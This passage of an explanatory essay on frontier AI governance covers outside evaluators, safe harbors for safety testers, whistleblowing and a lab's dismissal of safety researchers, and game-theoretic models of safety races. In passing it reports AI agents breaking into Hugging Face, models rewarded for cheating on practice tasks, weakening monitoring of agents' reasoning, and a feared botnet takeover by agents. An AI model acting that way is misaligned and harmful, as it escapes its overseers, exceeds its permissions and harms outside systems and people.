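Brundage and colleagues worry that evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill have a conflict of interest. METR's record with Anthropic is some evidence that goodwill can survive criticism. METR published a critical review in May, and by August Anthropic was giving it more data than before. But Anthropic is only one developer, and it was about to sell shares to the public and had good reason to look open. A company that reacted badly could decline to invite the evaluator back, and confidentiality might keep the public from learning why.

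### Researchers without a contract

Most academics and independent researchers have no contract and use the product under the same terms of service as any customer. Those terms commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which is what a safety tester has to try. A researcher who tests the safeguards by asking a thousand times for help with a weapon looks much the same in the company's logs as someone who wants the weapon. The company can close the researcher's account, and in principle it could sue. It's hard to say how much research this prevents, because there is no record of the studies nobody attempted.

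The usual proposal is a legal safe harbor, a rule that protects people from lawsuits if they test in good faith and follow agreed practices. Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers and developers create targeted ones. They base the idea on penetration testing, in which a company gives skilled outsiders permission to attack its systems under agreed rules. Developers would also have to stop banning people for legitimate tests, or at least offer a quick appeal, because a researcher who loses an account can't continue testing.

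The main objection is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Brundage and colleagues would make the protection conditional on following established best practices, and they want to avoid a "liability gap", in which someone causes harm and nobody is held responsible. Someone would also have to decide who meets the conditions. If the developer decides, it could exclude critics it dislikes. A university or public agency would be a better judge, though probably slower.

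Bug bounties, or rewards for reporting flaws, are a partial substitute. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta for a program that covers catastrophic risks. Companies pay for the kinds of flaws they have asked about, so these programs suit a researcher who has found a way past a filter better than one who thinks the company is filtering for the wrong thing.

Even with full legal protection, independent researchers couldn't confirm the details of the product they were testing. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes substitute a weaker version of a model at busy times without telling anyone. A safe harbor would greatly increase the number of people looking for flaws in public models, but it wouldn't let them examine the models that companies keep internal.

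### Employees as a check

Employees already have access, and they can notice problems that no tester thought to look for. Whether they report them depends on the company's rules and how it has treated people who spoke up before. Whistleblowing is the subject of 16 of the 34 questions in the Future of Life Institute's company survey and three of the four indicators in its governance category: whether the company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who report problems.

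Anthropic earned a B for governance, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. Alibaba got a D-, and Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. The fourth indicator behind these grades is company structure, so they don't measure whistleblowing alone.

Meta shows the clearest gap between policy and practice. Its written policy scored reasonably well, but the institute criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, in which someone promises not to criticize the company. The institute urged Z.ai to set up a whistleblowing policy even though nobody had reported an incident there. That seems right, since employees will make few complaints if they have no clear way to do so.

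OpenAI received its C before the most serious dispute over how a lab treats its safety staff. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. OpenAI has not said publicly what else the misconduct involved.

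The researchers call this a pretext. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him in a meeting that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He denies sharing any intellectual property, and the group's letter says he removed sensitive details from material before passing it on.

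Both accounts involve communication with outside safety organizations, but they differ on whether the researchers broke the rules and whether that was why OpenAI fired them. No outsider can settle this without seeing the messages. Mowshowitz reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but those outsiders hadn't seen the evidence. OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying so little, and a company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets.

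The dismissals could weaken outside oversight whichever account is true. METR's investigation depended on OpenAI staff answering its questions, and employees who can't tell which answers might get them fired have a reason to say less. In their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the three said they feared their former colleagues were already more hesitant to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve its ability to monitor models. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations and was still committed to bringing in evaluators, according to KJZZ. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators would protect both the company's secrets and the employees who answer questions.

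Others left by choice. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. KJZZ reports that the Hugging Face hack contributed to the decision. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Brundage's co-authors, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies.

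One reason for safety staff to leave is that their presence makes a company look careful even when it overrules them. OpenAI's history supports this worry. TNW, a technology news site, reports that the company promised a fifth of its computing power to a "Superalignment" team in 2023 and dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded a successor team in February 2026 after 16 months. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes an August report that the company had also broken up its Preparedness team. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that the leaders of that research all reported to its head of safety.

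The argument for staying is that someone has to be inside to notice problems and help outsiders find them. Korbak could do both until OpenAI dismissed him. If the most worried people leave, the remaining staff will presumably be slower to object. Those who stay can also act together, which makes them harder to punish. Wang said that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all frontier lab employees.

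Leaving a lab can be useful too. Miles Brundage, who headed OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, resigned in October 2024 and went on to lead the main proposal for independent audits. But former employees' inside knowledge goes out of date quickly in this industry. The case for staying seems strongest for people who can still delay a decision or speak to evaluators, and weak for anyone who can do neither.

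### Who can stop a release?

In November METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about one of the company's own safety thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that, on her reading of her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

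Sam McCandlish of Anthropic replied that the company would publish its own analysis of how it measured up to the policy, according to ETV Bharat. Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed the line the policy sets, but METR's disagreement makes it harder to decide quietly, which would have been easy a year earlier.

Executives may be able to overrule a company's internal safety bodies. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The institute also says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

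In June, the US Commerce Department used export restrictions to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public launch. The department's testing center could in principle supply the evidence for such an order. But export controls mainly restrict who may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to dealing with a model that misbehaves on its developer's own computers, as OpenAI's agents did before anyone outside the company knew about them.

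## Why might companies that want safety still cut it?

Developers mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release, so safety depends heavily on what they gain or lose by being careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that competition can lead AI companies to take less care than they would all like. All three were at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. They reason from incentives rather than from data on what companies do, and they leave open whether an AI race would cause this problem.

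Developing an AI system safely includes testing it throughout, studying its likely effects on society, and delaying or abandoning it if the evidence that it is safe isn't good enough. This work costs money, but the time it takes may matter more, because a company that gets to market first can lock in customers and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do.

### Why ordinary incentives may be weaker for AI

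Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that drug companies bear much of the cost of their own failures. Customers avoid products they believe are dangerous, courts award damages, and regulators can keep a medicine off the market.

AI companies face the same pressures in a weaker form. Customers can avoid a dangerous product only if they can recognize it. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, whose safety ordinary users can't judge for themselves, and add that even experts find it hard to explain a neural network's decisions. Specialists also struggle to measure these systems, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Waiting to see which products cause accidents is a poor way for customers to judge safety if the first serious accident might be irreversible.

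Some of the harm also falls on people who never chose the product. A brake fault in a car, like the one behind a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens, endangers pedestrians as well as drivers. With AI, the harm can fall further from the buyer. If a court uses biased software to decide who stays in jail before trial, the accused suffer rather than the court. If AI makes people trust online sources less, it's hard to say whom they should sue.

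Liability is also limited by what a company owns. Once damages exceed that amount, a larger disaster costs the company nothing extra. New European product liability rules fill part of the gap that Askell and colleagues described in 2019 by making manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't at fault. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the rules cover AI and other software and are likely to lead to more claims. They apply to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, a date set by the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). But they may not cover a model that its developer uses only internally, and they can't make a bankrupt company pay.

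Regulators have the same trouble judging AI systems as customers do, and companies can move to countries with looser rules. In 2019, few rules applied specifically to AI. California, New York and the EU have since passed laws that build on developers' own safety frameworks, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes, but these laws may inherit the frameworks' weaknesses.

Commercial incentives prevent some harms better than others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, but that frontier developers neglect research on catastrophic risks. This seems plausible, because a company whose chatbot often gives wrong answers soon loses customers, while one that ignores a one-in-a-thousand disaster will probably never notice any effect on sales.

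### How competition makes care a collective action problem

If one company saves time by testing less, its chance of finishing first goes up and its rivals' chances go down, so each rival has a reason to test less too. If they all do, they end up in about the same positions as before, but with riskier products. This is a collective action problem. Every company would gain if all of them cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. A price war has the same structure, except that the public benefits from the low prices. To cooperate on safety, companies only have to maintain an acceptable level of care, and they can still compete on everything else.

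Askell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game between two companies. The table below shows one company's payoffs, with numbers chosen for illustration. Its rival faces the same choices and payoffs.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | a = 10 | b = 0 |
| **Company cuts safety** | c = 12 | d = 4 |

So *a* is the company's payoff when both are careful, *b* its payoff when it alone is careful, *c* its payoff when it alone cuts safety, and *d* its payoff when both cut safety. The company has to choose without knowing what its rival will do. If *p* is the probability it assigns to the rival being careful, then being careful pays when

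pa + (1−p)b > pc + (1−p)d

The left side is the company's expected payoff from care, and the right side is its expected payoff from cutting safety. With these numbers, care is worth 10p and cutting safety is worth 4 + 8p, which is larger for every possible value of p. Even a company certain that its rival will be careful gets 12 by cutting safety and only 10 by being careful. Both companies therefore cut safety however much they trust each other, and each gets 4 when both could have had 10 by being careful.

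Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. Each one changes a single term in the condition.

| Factor | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High Trust | p rises | Companies show each other how they decide on releases |
| Shared Upside | a rises | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low Exposure | b rises | A careful company keeps its customers even if its rival launches first |
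| Low Advantage | c falls | Customers leave a company that is less safe than its rival |
| Shared Downside | d falls | Courts make both companies pay for the harm they cause |

Suppose a company loses 5 in sales if customers learn that it is less safe than its rival. This penalty lowers c from 12 to 7, which is a case of Low Advantage. It doesn't affect d, because customers have no safer company to turn to when both cut safety. Cutting safety is now worth 4 + 3p, so being careful is the better choice once p exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. Trust can therefore decide the outcome, which it couldn't do before the penalty.

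If liability also lowers d from 4 to 2, an example of Shared Downside, the threshold falls to 2/5. But if the companies still don't trust each other enough, both end up with 2 instead of 4. Raising b from 0 to 2 would lower the threshold by the same amount without making the bad outcome worse, so protecting careful companies from loss seems better than adding to everyone's losses.

A regulator could do more by imposing a fine of 5 on any company that cuts safety, whatever its rival does. That would reduce c to 7 and d to −1, so being careful would be the better choice even for a company sure that its rival was careless. Companies would no longer need to trust each other, but the regulator would have to be able to catch the ones that cut safety.

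Companies can also change the payoffs. Askell and colleagues recommend four strategies: correcting false beliefs about AI risks and rivals' intentions, working together on shared research problems, opening development to more outside scrutiny, and rewarding high safety standards. Scrutiny matters because a company can hardly be confident that its rival will cooperate if it can't see what the rival is doing. They suggest that rivals open up gradually, so that neither risks much at any one step.

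Real companies can choose among many levels of caution, can neglect safety without meaning to, and may disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement. They also interact repeatedly, so a company that cuts safety this year may face retaliation next year. Askell and colleagues therefore think that modeling the race as a one-time game makes cooperation look harder than it is. But they add that very fast progress would make the race more like a one-time game, since an early lead could settle it before anyone could retaliate.

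### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety competitors would give up. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

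Only the winning team's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its rival can win by choosing slightly less than 0.2. That gives the rival almost a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to losing. To prevent this, the leader cuts its own safety to 0.3. The rival could now win only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. So the leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead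 divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so with enmity of 0.5 the same leader could choose 0.6.

The calculation is different when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this was close to the situation in AI research at the time, because teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing to an equally safe rival. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, the cut raises the chance of disaster by ε. These effects balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

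The table below applies their formulas with μ = 2, so the largest possible difference in capability counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Chance of disaster when teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

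For the same number of teams, lower enmity reduces the risk wherever the risk isn't already zero. Going from two teams to five increases the risk in every row. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, similarly finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to about 1%. Still, they recommend encouraging teams to merge in most situations. In 2018, OpenAI promised something similar. It said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was about to build artificial general intelligence first, and would help it instead.

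Lowering enmity may be more practical than merging companies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that whoever wins will donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. The pledge makes losing less painful, because the winner keeps less and the losers value some of what the donations pay for. Competitors then act as if enmity were lower, so the leader can take more precautions. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a careful company doesn't have to make the sacrifice alone. But it may be hard to enforce, because a company that had just built the most powerful technology in the world might be able to ignore a contract.

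### Does it help to know how close a rival is?

The model's most surprising result is that sharing information can increase the risk. In the table above, the risk is highest when everyone's capabilities are public, because teams that learn they are nearly level cut the most safety. This may support secrecy in some cases, but with two teams, μ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's.

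It also depends on assuming that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a weaker competitor sometimes finishes first. It finds that public information is then safer than private information, except when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Competitors that learn they are far apart compete less, and this usually outweighs the danger from those that learn they are close. The model is about states building military technology, but companies face a similar trade-off. People may also respond to a gap in ways the model doesn't include. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

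These results are about information on capability, such as METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. That estimate could make rivals either give up some ground or cut corners to catch up. Publishing which tests a company ran, or how long it delayed a release, instead shows rivals that the company is being careful, which raises p in the two-company game. The game models therefore give little reason to keep safety practices secret, even if they leave some doubt about publishing the capabilities of unreleased systems.

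### When does regulating a race help?

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who compete in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing best rather than calculate carefully. Each developer can always take precautions, never take them, or start out careful and then copy its rival's last move. Precautions cost money and take time. A developer that skips them moves *v* times as fast, but it has a probability *r* of a setback that wipes out its gains.

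When the final prize is close and much larger than the income along the way, the outcome depends on two thresholds. Two careless developers get the prize v times as fast as two careful ones but lose it with probability r, so both would do better by being careful if r is above 1 − 1/v. But careful behavior spreads only if r is above 1 − 1/(3v). This threshold is higher because a careless developer racing a careful one takes the whole prize. It matches the condition of Askell and colleagues with p set at one half.

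If skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers are careful anyway, so a safety rule changes little. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off being careful, but carelessness spreads, so a rule helps. Below 33%, they do better by taking the risk, so a rule makes them worse off. The range where a rule helps grows when more than two developers compete, because a single careless competitor can win the race.

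When the prize is far away, steady income matters more than the prize, and careful strategies tend to win without help. If the risk of a setback is low, developers here can be more careful than is good for them, and Han and colleagues would encourage them to take more risks.

That conclusion depends heavily on whose payoffs are counted. Han and colleagues measure social welfare as the average payoff of the developers themselves. In an extension, the developers share the damage from a setback, but the model still leaves out harm to the public. This is why a 30% chance of a setback can be acceptable in the model. That risk might be reasonable if the worst outcome is a failed product, but not if the setback could kill people who had no part in the race. Once their losses are counted, a safety rule becomes worthwhile at a much lower risk. The result is therefore useful as a warning against strict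 rules for harmless products, but it is a poor guide to catastrophic risk.

Unsafe behavior also depends on which developers compete with each other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran the same game on networks where a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe behavior was much less common, which reduced the need for regulation. But the leading frontier labs nearly all compete directly with one another, so the original game is probably closer to their situation.

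### What if the assumptions are wrong?

These arguments assume that being first is valuable, but later entrants can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that these benefits often outweigh those of being first, and they describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. If coming first is worth little, c is no longer much higher than a, and companies have little reason to race. In Gan's model, they would also have little reason to race if every lab published its findings at once, because none could get ahead.

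Companies would still spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders, because even a monopoly doesn't bear the full cost of that harm. But the remedy would be liability or regulation, and agreements between rivals would achieve much less. For now, the assumption looks sound for frontier AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that first-mover advantages are significant and raise research spending. AI development may have no end point, but closely matched companies still have reason to keep speeding up to stay ahead.

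It is less clear that safety work slows a company down. The models generally assume that it does, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) still includes an "alignment tax", meaning progress lost to safety testing. But some safety work improves the product. When Anthropic removed practice tasks that rewarded cheating, it presumably also made Claude more useful, since customers don't want a model that fakes its results. Companies will probably do this kind of work even without a norm or agreement. The argument by Askell and colleagues requires only the weaker assumption that safety work speeds up development less than other uses of the same money.

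Safety probably goes together with progress for some work and conflicts with it for the rest, and only the conflicts can cause a race to the bottom. Delaying a launch for outside testers, withholding a profitable model and preparing for disasters that may never happen all take time and bring few customers. Competition would put the most pressure on these precautions, so shared norms could add the most there. Even helpful safety research may reduce risk less than expected. In Gan's model, labs race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels 26–34% of the benefit.

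Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit in order to study the worst case. They don't believe this is true, and they warn that treating companies this way can make it true. In their view, other motives, such as employees' concern for the public, nearly always favor more care. If so, a is higher and c is lower than they would be if only profit mattered, and cooperation is easier than the two-company game implies.

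Good motives can also give a company a reason to race. If its leaders believe their rivals are reckless, they will see a rival's victory as a danger to the world and not just a loss of business. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this counts as high enmity, which makes the race more dangerous even if nobody is greedy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains an argument of this kind. The original policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026, and one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the new policy, the company argues that developers face a collective action problem: if one paused while others continued, those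 with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. If so, b in the two-company game is low for the public as well as for the company.

The argument could be correct, but any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use it, and they can't all be right. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It has kept commitments to meet stricter standards if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. These commitments are of little use unless developers can check on one another.

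## Could rivals slow down together without a regulator?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down together. He uses "pacing" to mean building AI slowly enough that companies have time to make each model safe and outside evaluators have time to confirm it, but not halting training. He had changed his mind for two reasons. First, AI had begun helping to build the next generation of AI, and progress had become much faster since about the summer. Second, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

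Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this step lets others check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow the company down. The second step would need a government exemption from competition law.

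Many people in the industry had already backed the general idea in the July 28 open letter that Jasmine Wang signed. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it too. But they asked for the means to slow down in case it became necessary, which is easier to support than a slowdown. In its own statement on the letter, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

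The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all expressed support for Amodei's September proposal, though they may not have meant the same thing by it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk of xAI thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The race would then continue inside the companies, where outsiders see least. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". For now, any slowdown would therefore depend on the companies themselves.

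### "We will if you will"

In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) lists the conditions that Anthropic thinks a credible pause must meet. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it, and who decides. Anthropic also worried that someone might use a slowdown to "jump ahead in secret", as quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*.

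These conditions are demanding, but a pause could meet some of them. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a pause starts when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The developer of that model stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models. They all resume once the danger has been dealt with and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

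According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Anthropic, by contrast, has offered to match its rivals' restraint. If every company simply matches the others, they could all keep their word whether they slow down or race.

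### A game with two stable outcomes

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, analyze when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. Each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits; otherwise there is no danger.

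A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's does. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both profits grow at *α* − *β* when both firms race. If both instead keep pace with safety research, their profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but they avoid the disaster. With a discount rate of *r*, the value of each course to a firm, as a multiple of its current yearly profit, is

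pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Here *λ* is the effective hazard, the constant yearly rate of disaster that would give racing the same value as it has under the changing risk. Setting the two expressions equal shows that pacing is worth at least as much as racing when *λ* is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the growth that each firm gives up when both slow down.

Suppose safety research moves at half the maximum speed (*g* = 0.5), with *α* = 0.3, *β* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.2. Pacing then beats racing once the hazard exceeds 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or nearly a 5% chance of disaster a year. At a hazard of 0.10, pacing is worth 6.7 years of current profit to each firm, compared with 5 for racing.

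But the firms may race anyway. At a hazard of 0.05, pacing becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by abandoning it alone. Racing also remains an equilibrium until the hazard passes (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 0.15 here. This second cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth at rate *α*, while its rival's progress still hurts it at rate *β*. Each firm gains something back from the other's restraint only when both slow down.

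| Effective hazard | With these numbers | Which course can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.05 | Racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.15 | Pacing |

In the middle range, what the firms do depends on what they expect of each other. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different numbers, in which one firm has a small lead and must decide whether to slow down while its rival catches up. Racing is worth 0.345 to the leader. Slowing down is worth 0.340 if the rival keeps racing after it draws level, and their formulas give 0.370 if the rival then slows down too. So by slowing down, the leader loses about 1.5% if the rival keeps racing and gains about 7% if the rival also slows down. It should try slowing down if it thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to do the same.

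A norm can therefore change the outcome here without any fine or reward, by raising that estimate. Public promises, signed letters and visible delays can all raise it. The 17% figure is not evidence about real companies, because Fudenberg and Koh chose the risk in this example to fall between the two cutoffs. A larger lead or a more valuable market would change the figure.

### What restraint would cost the leader

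In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader waits and loses its lead. The leader therefore gives up its commercial advantage there, whereas Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An agreement that froze every company in its current position would suit the leader much better, but the others would have little reason to sign it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. That lead is a good reason to ask which kind of slowdown Anthropic would accept, but it also means that Anthropic has the most to lose from the kind that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

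Restraint is also easier to establish before capabilities get far ahead of safety research. If the gap is already very large, the leader in the model races forever. Existing AI systems stay dangerous during a pause, so the firm would give up growth for a long time while still facing much of the risk. Companies that wait for proof of serious danger may therefore find that slowing down is no longer in their interest.

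When the hazard is low, norms can't produce lasting restraint between these firms, because each does better by racing, whatever the other does. This may explain why the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause failed. Felstead says no lab paused because none could be confident that the others would follow. The companies may instead have thought the danger was too small to justify a pause even if everyone joined, in which case more trust wouldn't have helped.

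Like the simulation by Han and colleagues, this model leaves out harm to the public. In the worked example above, both firms would choose to race despite a 4% yearly chance of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace if they also counted losses to society.

Faster safety research would make restraint easier. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the worked example, the cutoffs would fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06. The firms would then give up less growth by pacing, since they could go faster without getting ahead of safety research. The model treats the speed of safety research as fixed, but companies can share safety findings and pay for more research. Both would help even if the companies never agreed on a speed limit.

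### How much does one lab's restraint achieve?

Gan estimates how much a common rule would slow development between the point when AI can automate machine learning engineering and the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Racing labs choose 50% and reach the second point in 18 months. The rule that would maximize the labs' combined payoff sets the share at 0.06%, which lengthens the period to 69 months.

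This is close to stopping capability research. The labs still finish in under six years because, in the model, their computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share eventually supports a lot of research. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, the best share would be 7.7%.

Gan explains the difference by calculating how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the hazard before a lab accepted it. Under a common rule the answer is 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate. Competition raises this hurdle in two ways. A catastrophe would ruin all three labs, but each lab counts only its own third of the danger that its speed adds. Gan calls this the hazard externality, and it triples the hurdle to 0.75. The labs are also competing for a prize, commercial leadership, and a lab that delays is less likely to win it. With *N* labs, the full hurdle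 is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

where *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With these numbers, a lab that is a year ahead has 2.5 times a rival's chance of winning the prize.

| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
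| Three labs racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | – | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

Removing the contest for the prize reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. If the labs already counted all the danger they added, the chance would be 33%, and removing the contest after that would account for only 39% of the total reduction. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65% of the reduction to removing the contest. The contest and the labs' failure to count all the danger they add make each other worse, so a policy aimed at either one could do a lot of good.

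One lab acting alone achieves much less. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as if the rule bound all three. Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge by every lab would fail, because each would gain by speeding up again.

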